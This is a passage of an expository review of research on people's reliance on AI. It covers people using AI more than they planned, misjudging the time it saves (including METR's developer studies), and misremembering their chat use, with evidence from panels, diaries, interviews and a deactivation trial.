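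The speedup illusion can't by itself explain why people used AI more than others said they would. The people who expected AI to save almost a minute on the average task also wanted it for only a third of the tasks. They already held this mistaken belief when they stated their preferences, so it should have raised those as much as it raised actual use. The belief could widen the gap only if it grew once people started using AI, or if saving time mattered more to them when they faced the task than it did in advance. Correcting the belief might reduce AI use and still leave people using it more than they planned.

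### How one use leads to another

The third experiment tested whether experience with AI affects people's later choice to use it. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks they had to do with AI, two they had to do alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

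Nearly all of this difference came from the people who started with AI, who went on to use it more than the questionnaire group did. Those who started alone used it about as much as the questionnaire group, so doing two tasks unaided did not reduce later AI use. In the reminder experiments, by contrast, people tended to continue with whichever method they had started with.

The researchers assigned the starting tasks at random, so differences in taste can't explain the result. The one-prompt rule and the low stakes are also poor explanations, since they applied equally to everyone. The experiment doesn't show why the first two tasks mattered. People who had to use the chatbot had learned how it worked, so using it again took them less effort. They may also have inferred that the researchers wanted them to use it. One person kept using the chatbot simply because they already were, which Yu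 and colleagues would call inertia.

False beliefs about speed may have contributed to the extra AI use. Participants generally agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but those who had started with AI agreed less strongly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But the researchers asked about this only after the final tasks. Participants who had just used AI to find another word for "enjoy" might then have persuaded themselves that it was quicker, so the belief could be a result of the extra use rather than its cause.

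The experiment also ended within minutes, so it can't show that people form a lasting habit. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar short-term effect in a different setting. They asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then ignored the choice and randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, in the other, so the effect doesn't seem specific to GPT-4o.

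The comparison with Yu and colleagues is less close than these numbers make it look. About two-thirds of the participants wanted to talk to an AI at first. That share stayed much the same after they talked to an AI but fell considerably after they talked to a human. Most of the difference therefore came from people who talked to a human and liked it better than they expected. In the experiment with simple tasks, trying the alternative to AI changed nothing.

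Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Participants' preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This suggests that such a shift can outlast a single session. However, the researchers asked whom people would like to talk to about personal matters, so the result doesn't show whether using AI for arithmetic for a month would lead someone to use it for more arithmetic.

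### Confidence and beliefs about AI

If using AI changes people's confidence, that could help explain why one use leads to another. For *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan. The researchers prepared the prompts and replies beforehand, so everyone who received advice on an event got the same suggestions.

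In the first study, 200 people could ask for advice or decline it. Those who asked for it started out more confident in AI and less confident in themselves. Afterwards, people who had taken advice were more confident in AI, while people who had declined it were more confident in themselves. Each choice seemed to reinforce the confidence that led to it, but the people who made different choices may have differed in other ways too.

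A second study with 300 people avoided this problem by randomly assigning who received advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People ask for advice more when they trust the AI and less when they trust themselves, so these changes should have opposite effects on their next decision. The experiment therefore doesn't show that advice increases reliance overall. It does suggest that reliance needn't feel like growing dependence, since people may feel more capable after getting help.

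That feeling was not always justified. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan and offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step. Someone in this position has little reason to use the assistant less, because both of them seem to be doing well.

People also form beliefs about an assistant on one kind of task and apply them to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures with what appeared to be the same AI. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy varied by task. Participants repeatedly estimated how accurate it was and decided whether to accept its answer or act on their own.

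When people moved to a new kind of task, those whose last estimate of the AI's accuracy had been 10 points higher gave a first estimate for the new task that was 3 to 4 points higher. If one person finishes the grammar tasks believing the AI is right 90% of the time and another believes 70%, we would expect their first estimates for travel planning to differ by about 6 to 8 points. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational and argue that users should start afresh. That seems too strict, because an assistant's skill at one task is often some evidence of its skill at another. Relying on that evidence is risky, though, because the assistant's accuracy can differ sharply between tasks that look equally easy.

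People corrected these estimates slowly as they gained experience. Biswas and colleagues found that they moved about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A standard way to model this learning is to treat a person's starting belief as a number of imagined past results. Suppose she believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it succeed 8 times out of 10. If she then sees it get 5 out of 10 right, the combined record is 13 successes out of 20, so she should lower her estimate to 65%. Moving half as far would leave her at about 72.5%.

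People's decisions to accept the AI's answers depended mainly on their estimates of its accuracy, and less on their confidence in themselves. Someone could therefore exceed a plan without any lapse of self-control. For example, a person who plans to use AI only for grammar may find it reliable and, within days, let it choose her hotels. If it chooses hotels badly, she will probably realise this more slowly than she should. Slow learning can also keep a person who starts out distrusting a good assistant from using it enough.

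### Software developers' predictions about speed

The best-known case of people misjudging how much time AI saves comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with 16 developers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. AI increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

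These developers made predictions about familiar work, and their two-hour tasks were closer to ordinary employment than naming a colour is. Using AI didn't correct their mistaken beliefs, nor did it correct those of the participants in the third experiment by Yu and colleagues. But METR asked how much time AI would save, not how often the developers would use it, so the experiment shows that they misjudged the benefits of AI and doesn't measure a gap between predicted and actual use.

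The size of the slowdown is less certain than the fact that the developers misjudged AI's effect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% when averaging proportionally across tasks and 24% when comparing total hours. Corrected for the small number of developers, the uncertainty range around the 19% figure runs from almost exactly zero to about 42%. Even at the low end, AI would have made almost no difference to their speed, so the developers would still have been wrong to believe it saved them 20% of their time.

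The average also doesn't show how often AI was a bad choice. Developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A developer who used AI selectively might have saved time even though the group lost time overall.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time returning developers took by 18%, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. For new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more. If the estimate for returning developers is about right, AI was now saving them roughly as much time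 as they had wrongly believed it was a few months earlier.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI seemed most useful. Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

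METR has since tried cheaper methods, which give higher and less certain figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the difference may come from using the time saved for less important tasks, such as building an elaborate dashboard that they wouldn't have built by hand. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier mistake.

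METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long, and METR treats them as a loose upper limit on the real benefit. By 2026, AI was probably saving many programmers time, but their own impressions of how much were still unreliable.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is a sign of how much they had come to rely on it. One compared going back to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Their reluctance could reflect dependence or an accurate judgement of how useful the tool was. Pay may also have played a part, since METR had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour, and without AI it takes longer to get the satisfaction of finishing a task.

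## Chat histories compared with what users report

The developers in METR's first experiment misjudged how much time AI had saved them even after they had finished the work. People can also misremember how much they used AI and what they used it for, which is a problem for any study that relies on asking them. The woman who planned to use AI on 6 tasks used it on 12 and would have wanted about 9. If she remembers only 9, she will report that she exceeded her plan by 3 tasks instead of 6, and she will report no regret because she thinks she used it as much as she wanted.

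Researchers can check users' memories of their AI use against their chat histories. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their past conversations. In a method called data donation, users share these files or statistics drawn from them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used this method to study 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

### Asking for a judgement or for help in reaching one

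Cheng and colleagues focused on personal questions that have no agreed right answer. They say that people use AI as an oracle when they ask it to make the judgement or decision for them, rather than asking for information or ideas and then deciding for themselves. For example, a user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a verdict from the AI, but could instead ask "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" and judge for themselves. Similarly, a user who says "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" hands over a decision they would keep by asking "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?"

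The researchers drew the same distinction for two other activities, interpreting people's behaviour and writing personal messages. This gave them four judgement-seeking roles for AI and four helping roles. Chat messages about facts, code or fiction fit none of these roles.

The labels describe how people word their requests, so they measure reliance imperfectly. Someone may ask whether her manager was unfair and ignore the answer, or ask for options and take the first one.

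Participants uploaded their histories to a website, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each message. The researchers received only the labels, dates and totals, never the conversations. To check the labels, they had two expert annotators classify 219 messages, chosen to include rare roles as well as common ones. The first annotator gave the same label as the model to 72% of them, when chance alone would have produced about 14%. On the usual scale for such comparisons, Cohen's kappa, this gives

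κ = (0.72 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.67

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two annotators also scored 0.67 with each other, so the model was about as consistent with a human as a second human would be.

The model labelled slightly too many messages as judgement-seeking. Each annotator accepted 94 of the 120 labels. They classed about half of the other messages as requests for help and the rest as neither kind of personal request. The model was worst at recognising requests to interpret someone's behaviour. One annotator accepted only 9 of its 30 labels for these, and the other accepted 14.

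### How requests changed over time

Participants roughly doubled the number of messages they sent each year. To find out whether their personal questions also changed, the researchers used a model in which each person has their own starting point:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βt

Here p is the chance that a personal question asks for a judgement, α is the person's own baseline and t is time in years. Because each person has their own α, the trend can't come from newcomers with different habits joining late. The odds of asking for a judgement grew by a factor of 1.40 a year, with an uncertainty range from 1.20 to 1.63. Someone who asked for a judgement in half of their personal questions would do so in about 58% of them a year later.

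As a share of all messages, however, requests for a judgement stayed flat. An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Personal questions | 200 | 343 |
| Requests for a judgement | 100 | 200 |
| Requests for a judgement, as a share of personal questions | 50% | 58% |
| Requests for a judgement, as a share of all messages | 10% | 10% |

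In the real data, the share of judgement-seeking messages stayed flat partly because people less often asked AI to write personal messages from scratch, which counts as judgement-seeking. Excluding the writing roles, the odds that a message asked for a judgement rose by a factor of 1.30 each year.

The number of judgement requests per person grew 2.27-fold a year, only slightly faster than the number of messages overall. Most of that growth came from people using AI more for everything, so it is weak evidence that people are especially drawn to being told what to do. The growth still matters to anyone worried about how many personal decisions people take to AI.

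The trend is also less certain in the early years, because the first three months of data contain 82 messages from three people, while the last three contain 23,714 from all 52. The histories came only from ChatGPT and Claude, so a person who switched to one of them from another assistant would appear to be using AI more. The models also improved over these years, and people may have asked for more verdicts because the verdicts got better. Experiments in the same paper suggest that a chatbot's manner also affects how often people ask it for judgements. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations, Cheng and colleagues found no overall change in the judgement-seeking share between April 2023 and May 2024.

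### What users remembered

Before uploading anything, participants marked which of the eight roles they had given AI in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers, so they did only a little better than chance.

Participants tended to understate their use of AI in judgement-seeking roles and overstate their use of it in helping roles. When a judgement-seeking role was among a person's three most common uses, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for helping roles. When a person ranked a helping role in their top three, it was among their three rarest uses 40% of the time, compared with 12% for judgement-seeking roles. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at messages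 from the past six months, so the mismatch did not arise simply because participants described recent habits while the histories reflected old ones.

The survey's wording may explain part of the mismatch. It described one helping role as getting more information to make a judgement, which could include reading up on mortgages or comparing two laptops. The model applied that label only to requests for different considerations or perspectives on a question of right and wrong. Participants ranked this role second, but it came second to last in their chat histories. Many may have been thinking of ordinary factual questions, which the model did not assign to any of the eight roles.

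People may also remember why they asked a question better than how they phrased it. Someone who types "Should I apply for this job?" may want a second opinion to weigh against her own. She could honestly report that she used AI to think through her options, while the model records a request for a decision. Cheng and colleagues described each role in plain language to reduce this problem, but they accept that participants and the model may still have understood the roles differently.

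They also point out that 92% of participants later agreed that their report was accurate. This is somewhat reassuring, since the report included examples of each person's own messages, but people can be generous judges of such reports. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) gave 82 people a summary of their chats from 2025, and participants called it accurate too. The model that wrote these summaries was instructed to be witty and "slightly ruthless", and it gave everyone three warning signs whether or not they had a problem. The 73% of participants who received a warning about overreliance are therefore weak evidence of how common overreliance is.

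*LLMs as Oracles* didn't ask participants in advance how they expected or meant to use AI, so their errors don't count as a forecast gap or a plan gap. But the errors suggest how such gaps could last. If someone has resolved to make her own decisions but asks AI for verdicts every day, she will see no need to change as long as she thinks she mostly asks for options.

### What users wanted after seeing their histories

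After participants looked through their reports, the researchers asked how their current use of AI compared with the amount they ideally wanted. Of the 52 participants, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 said their use was about right, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. This question measures the preference gap almost directly, but it covers AI use in general, so it doesn't show how many people wanted to ask for fewer judgements.

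On average, the 23 participants who wanted to use AI less did not want to cut back drastically. The survey used a seven-point scale, where 4 meant "about right" and 7 meant much more than they wanted. The average across all participants was 4.62, which implies that the 23 averaged between about 5.6 and 5.9.

These answers are hard to interpret because participants saw the report on their AI use before answering. The report divided their requests into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The researchers avoided mentioning any harms of AI, but few people would be proud to be in the first category. One participant "felt a little gross" about it. Another wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" The report may have created some of the regret that the next question measured. It may also have made the answers better informed, because people who have forgotten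 how much they use AI can't say whether it is too much. To separate these effects, researchers could ask the question both before and after the report, and show a second group only a count of their messages.

When asked to describe one change they would make, 19 participants said they would seek fewer judgements from AI. The question assumed there was something to change, so it probably prompted some intentions that people would not have formed on their own. Even so, 7 wanted to use AI for more things and 6 planned no change. Most participants did not object to direct answers, since 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to decide, and 6 leaned towards being told.

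Nobody checked whether the 19 followed through on their intentions to change. Such intentions often fail, and some participants expected trouble. One knew they needed to use AI less but called it "kind of unavoidable" because of their work, which sounds more like outside pressure than a lapse of self-control. Another tended to let AI decide when they were stressed, but preferred to work things out alone once life returned to normal.

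### Who donates a chat history

Only 139 of the 932 people who started the survey for *LLMs as Oracles* qualified, mainly because the study required regular personal use and more than 50 past conversations. The results therefore describe established users, not the general public. The dropout after that is more worrying, since only 52 of the 139 completed the study. Some may have found it a nuisance to download their data and return another day, but others may not have wanted anyone to see their conversations.

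People who donate their chat histories can differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. It reports that the 237 users who shared their conversations were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than users who didn't share theirs. Fang and colleagues found that people worried about being judged, even though the software removed names and the researchers kept only the analysis.

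This could bias the results of *LLMs as Oracles* in either direction. If people with the most embarrassing requests stayed away, the histories understate how often users seek judgements. If people already uneasy about their AI use joined because they were curious to see a report, the study overstates how many want to cut back. A larger sample alone would not solve this. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 300 donated histories. Participants had to share their conversations, but the most reluctant people could still decline to join.

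A company that runs a chatbot can skip the download step. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used account identifiers to link survey answers to the same users' logged conversations. But the survey questions were mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so the answers can't be used to check how accurately people remember how much they use it.

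### Other comparisons with records

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students' reports of how much they used AI were closer to the records than their reports of what they used it for. Some students were allowed to use AI for a learning task and had a ChatGPT account for it. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to the account logs and by 60.9 points according to the students. Part of this difference may come from students without permission who used AI outside the logged accounts and admitted it, which would shrink the effect in the survey but not in the logs. The students' reports and the logs both showed that explaining concepts was the most common use, but students reported using AI to draft and edit text less often than the logs showed.

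Voncken's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (2025), found a similar pattern. It compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated chat histories. The two sources gave similar figures for sessions on a typical day and minutes per session, and the survey figure for weekly sessions was only about 2.5 higher. But survey respondents were far more likely to describe their typical prompt as a paragraph, while the histories contained many more one-line messages. The median number of task types was four in the histories and two in the survey. Short technical exchanges seem easy to forget. Voncken didn't link answers to histories, so he couldn't tell whether any individual remembered correctly, and with groups this small, he could have missed moderate differences in the amount of use.

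People also seem to describe the mix of their uses fairly well. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at a liberal arts college about ten academic tasks and found a pattern similar to that in Anthropic's usage data and in chat logs that other students had volunteered. This suggests that the students surveyed did not selectively hide embarrassing uses. It doesn't show that they reported the right amount, because a student who halved every figure would still describe the same mix.

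The gap is widest when researchers ask people whether they have ever used AI for something they might not want to admit. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied people who take paid surveys on Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. ChatGPT histories donated by 408 other workers showed that 68.4% of them had done so at least once.

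All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey respondents. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because even if everyone who admitted using AI was a weekly user, only about 18% of weekly users in the survey would have admitted it.

Forgetting could explain much of the rest. The donors had submitted about 1,750 studies each on average, and a single use of AI was enough to count someone as a user. Many could have forgotten asking ChatGPT about one question two years earlier. A model also decided which submissions had involved AI, and one wrong label among those 1,750 would count someone who had never used it as a user. Such errors have much less effect on the overall rate of AI assistance, which was just 1% of the 712,930 submissions. The 5% of workers with the most AI-assisted submissions accounted for 64% of these cases. So a typical worker who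 said she did her own surveys might have used AI at least once but still have done nearly all of them herself.

People seem more likely to hide their AI use when the question implies wrongdoing. Researchers can test for concealment with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. Some people get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share to whom it applies. If the averages are 1.20 without the statement and 1.34 with it, that share is 14%. Sehgal and colleagues asked only about help from AI, without suggesting that it broke any rules, and got 14.2% by this method, not significantly more than the 11.3% who admitted AI use directly. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, asked Vietnamese undergraduates about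 cheating with AI. The rate from their list experiment was almost three times the rate students admitted directly.

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. Reported use was 30 percentage points higher for peers than for the students themselves. The researchers suspect that students are ashamed to admit their own use, but KQED, an American public broadcaster, points out that the gap could also arise if students overestimate their peers' use. Without records of actual use, this method can't distinguish between the two explanations.

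Cheng and colleagues claim that people are poor at estimating their AI use, and cite experiments by Yu and colleagues on simple tasks as support. Yu and colleagues never asked participants to recall how much they had used AI, so the experiments don't support a claim about memory. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Verbeij and co-authors on how accurately adolescents report their social media use.

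Researchers have more evidence about phones and other digital media. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, a blog post by a company that sells research software, summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues of 106 comparisons between reported and logged use. The two were only moderately correlated, and people's reports rarely matched the logs. An earlier study by Scharkow found that some people overstate their use and others understate it, and that different characteristics predict each error. If the same is true of AI, researchers can't correct a survey by adding a standard amount to everyone's answer, because that would make the figures worse for people who already overstate their use.

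## Panels, diaries, interviews and enforced breaks

A chat history records what people asked for, but not whether they had meant to ask or would now like to stop. To find out, researchers have surveyed the same people repeatedly, collected diaries, interviewed students at length and paid people to go without AI. In one panel of American adults, respondents became less willing to hand over their work from one survey to the next, which would not be expected if familiarity steadily made people want to rely on AI more.

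### A ten-month panel

More than 1,000 Americans in this panel took part in six waves of surveys over ten months, according to an abstract carried by the podcast network WRKdefined. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The fall was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The abstract attributes this to calibration, meaning that people adjust how much they hand over as they learn what AI does well. It doesn't give the size of the fall.

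The country, number of participants and timetable match the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, which researchers in Tübingen, Germany, collected between September 2024 and July 2025, so this is almost certainly the same panel. Team members Luther and Sarigül report a related decline in *From Tools to Companions*. Participants' intention to use AI started high and fell, with a small upturn in the trend, regardless of how they saw AI. They increasingly saw it as a tool, whereas the researchers had expected them to see it more and more as a social partner and to want to use it more as a result.

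Many people left the panel, which could produce a decline by itself. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports 1,007 people in the first wave and 514 in the last, while *From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) reports 434 in the last. If 50 people rate their willingness at 5 and 50 rate it at 3, the average is 4. If 30 of the keener group and 20 of the others then drop out, the average falls to 3.8, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each person's answers with their own average. Ehrhardt's analysis does this, but it tests whether changes in trust predict later delegation.

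The starting point may also have been unusually high. The panel admitted only people who already used AI or were open to using it, and people who join a study of a new technology may be unusually enthusiastic about it at the time. Part of the fall could be a return to their usual level of interest. The last wave was in July 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so people may feel differently now.

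Even if willingness did fall, unintended reliance may have grown. Suppose the woman who planned to use AI on 6 tasks and used it on 12 becomes warier and plans to use it on only 4. If she uses it on 12 again, her plan gap grows from 6 tasks to 8, although she relies on AI no more than before. If she cuts back to 10, the gap stays at 6. The panel counts against the idea that people want to delegate more simply because they have got used to AI, but data on willingness alone can't show whether they kept to their plans.

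In Henestrosa's figures, the share of AI users was 76% or 77% in every wave, so the people who stayed in the panel did not give up AI in large numbers as their willingness to delegate fell. But a user could be someone who opens ChatGPT once a month or someone who has it open all day. The questionnaire for the last wave, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave6*, measures use more precisely, on a seven-point frequency scale from "never" to "several times a day". Researchers could compare these answers with the same people's willingness to delegate to see whether anyone used AI more while becoming less willing to hand tasks over.

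### Rising use and rising worry

The Tübingen researchers asked about delegating writing, which Luther and Kimmerle analyse in *Handing over the Pen*, and about letting AI make decisions. A person can become less willing to do either and still use AI more often to look things up or explain something. Respondents to a survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* were also more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. Those questions concerned decisions by institutions, such as whom to hire, but people might well feel the same about their own decisions.

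Growth in work tasks can also hide a fall in personal use when the two are counted together. Suppose a man has 20 personal and 20 professional writing tasks a month and gives AI half of each. A year later, his employer has doubled his professional tasks, and he still gives AI half of them, but he gives it only 30% of his personal ones. He now hands over 6 personal tasks and 20 professional ones. His reliance has risen from 20 tasks to 26, although he is no more willing to delegate either kind.

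Willingness can also rise when people use a tool built for one job. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people tried an AI system that helps organisers plan and coordinate. Their comfort with delegating planning tasks rose from roughly 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their self-rated reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75. They said its behaviour had become more predictable. This also looks like calibration, but in the opposite direction from the panel.

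American students' use of AI for homework has grown, and so has their worry about it. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports surveys by RAND, a research organisation, which had 1,214 respondents according to MeriTalk (2026). eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) and CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* report that the increase in use came largely from middle and high schools. K-12 Dive gives the figures for use at each level of school, and Education Week (2026) gives those for worry.

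| | Used AI for homework, May 2025 | December 2025 | Thought AI harms critical thinking, February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 30% | 46% | 48% | 68% |
| High school | 49% | 63% | 55% | 65% |
| All students, including college | 48% | 62% | 54% | 67% |

In December, 62% of students used AI for homework and 67% thought it harmful, so at least 62 + 67 − 100 = 29% did both. The same calculation for the earlier figures gives a minimum overlap of only 2%, so those could have been almost entirely different students.

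The real overlap was probably larger. CSBA reports that 78% of students who do not use AI thought it harmful. If these non-users are the 38% who did not use it for homework, they account for about 30 of the 67 percentage points. The other 37 points must come from users, so about 60% of users thought AI harmed critical thinking. Users were less worried than non-users, perhaps because some worried students avoid AI or because users find reasons not to worry.

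A student who believes that AI harms critical thinking may still be using it as much as she wants to. She may think that her own way of using it is safe, or that a free evening is worth the harm. She may also be wrong about the harm, and Heather Schwartz of RAND warned in Education Week that students' belief that AI does this harm doesn't prove that it does. RAND would have to ask students how much they had meant to use AI, or how much they would like to use it, for these surveys to be evidence about unintended reliance.

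Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) describes a more recent, nationally representative survey that asked American teenagers how they use AI. Fowler reports in *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking* that 70% of those aged 13 to 17 used AI for schoolwork, and 63% of these used it to get answers instead of working them out themselves. That is about 44% of all teenagers that age. They could choose several descriptions of their use, so someone who copies an answer once a month counts the same as someone who does it every night. The survey doesn't show how many of the teenagers had intended to work the answers out themselves, though a teacher might call much of this use overreliance.

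Adults seem to have used AI more even as their opinion of it fell. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from the American survey organisation NORC, describes growing use at work and in private life. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In several areas, more people thought that AI does a task about as well as a person, rather than better. Someone who thinks AI is only as good as a person still has reason to use it if it is quicker or easier.

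People's standards for acceptable use can also change within months. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave pilot study, the share of participants who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%. Some of this swing may be due to chance or a change in who answered. But if standards do move this much, a student could approve of her AI use in spring and regret it in autumn without having changed how she used it.

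### Diaries

Surveys taken months apart miss what happens between planning to use a chatbot and opening one, but diaries can capture some of it. In *Paradoxes in Human-AI Interaction* (Dhillon, Li and Dhillon, 2026), students kept diaries of their interactions with AI. Their use did not increase steadily, and emotional comfort, the demands of the task and ethical reflection all affected how they used it. Over time they moved from asking AI for help to creating things with it, and from broad scepticism to a sense of where it was useful.

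This fits the idea that some unplanned reliance is a reasonable change of plan. But the study was qualitative, and its abstract describes students' experience of using AI but mentions no record of what they had intended beforehand. A diary written only after use has the same weakness as any other recollection, because a student who gave in and used AI at midnight may write the next morning that she had always meant to.

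Researchers could measure a plan gap only if the students wrote down their intentions first. A student might note at breakfast that she plans to do her statistics exercises alone and have AI check her essay for mistakes. In the evening, she would record what she did and whether anything had changed, such as a deadline being moved up. After a month, researchers could see whether she relies on AI more than she planned mainly on bad days, and whether her plans become more realistic.

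Asking a participant each morning how much she plans to use AI might itself change what she does, so researchers could skip the question on randomly chosen days and check her chat history to see whether she uses AI more on those days.

### Students who resolve to stop

The 19 computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* described plans to limit their AI use that they had made and broken, some of them many times. The students came from four American research universities. Fellow undergraduates interviewed them between July and November 2025, because the researchers expected students to speak more freely to peers than to academics. One student described a cycle of using AI, feeling ashamed, resolving never to use it again and going back to it because an assignment was due. Another kept resolving to try the work alone first but turned to AI when stuck. Several compared their use to an addiction,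 though the interviewers never introduced the word.

These students knew their own pattern. Someone who has repeated the cycle several times and expects to repeat it again has a plan gap but little or no forecast gap, so better information about her habits would not help her much. She might want a limit or more time instead. A deadline or a pile of work drove nearly every cycle in the interviews, and one student described drowning in work.

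Shame did little to break the cycle. Students mostly responded by hiding their use, for instance by switching tabs when a professor walked past or dimming the screen. One student felt guilty for a couple of days after using AI, until it was time to focus on the next assignment. This student would probably give a researcher a different answer about regret the morning after a deadline than a week later.

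Regret can also come from stigma. One student felt bad even when only asking AI for an example problem, and associated AI with cheating although none of the student's teachers had explicitly banned it. If asked, this student might well report wanting to use AI less. But the reason could be other people's disapproval, in which case the regret would go away in a more accepting classroom, even if the student used AI just as much.

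Interviews like these can show that a pattern exists and how people experience it, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited students through computer science faculty and student organisations. They asked about responsibilities and about times when someone had seen the students using AI, and these questions are likely to bring out stories of discomfort. They also describe the cycles as frequent without counting the students who reported one. Even a count would have been imprecise with only 19 students. If 5 had described a cycle, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%. The Python course is a somewhat better guide, since 21 of 185 students (11%) reported dropping rules they valued, but those students had written their rules down at researchers' request.

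The accounts also don't show how often any one student gave in. The student who had come to feel that life "can't exist without it" reported using AI weekly, while most of the group used it daily or nearly so. The two who compared AI to a devil on the shoulder reported "bi-weekly" use. Frequency of use alone would not have identified these students as the ones having trouble. People may remember the assignments on which they gave in and forget those they finished alone, or they may feel out of control because each lapse matters to them, even if lapses are rare.

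### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also assign people to use AI and measure what changes, as Fang and co-authors did in a four-week randomised trial, published in 2025, on chatbot use and outcomes such as emotional dependence. Emotional dependence differs from unintended reliance, because someone can become attached to a chatbot while using it exactly as much as she planned. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, also point out that experiments which introduce people to AI can only show its effects on new users. They instead took AI away from 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT, about 84% of whom used it most often for productivity.

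The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. All of them installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants. It also checked their lists of recent ChatGPT conversations to detect use on other devices. The researchers relied on participants to admit using a different assistant on a phone, even though those who kept to the 14 days earned an $80 bonus.

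Most participants kept to the break. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. If everyone who dropped out had broken the rule, the shares would be 70% and 68%. A single message counted as a failure, so these figures don't show how many people went back to using AI regularly.

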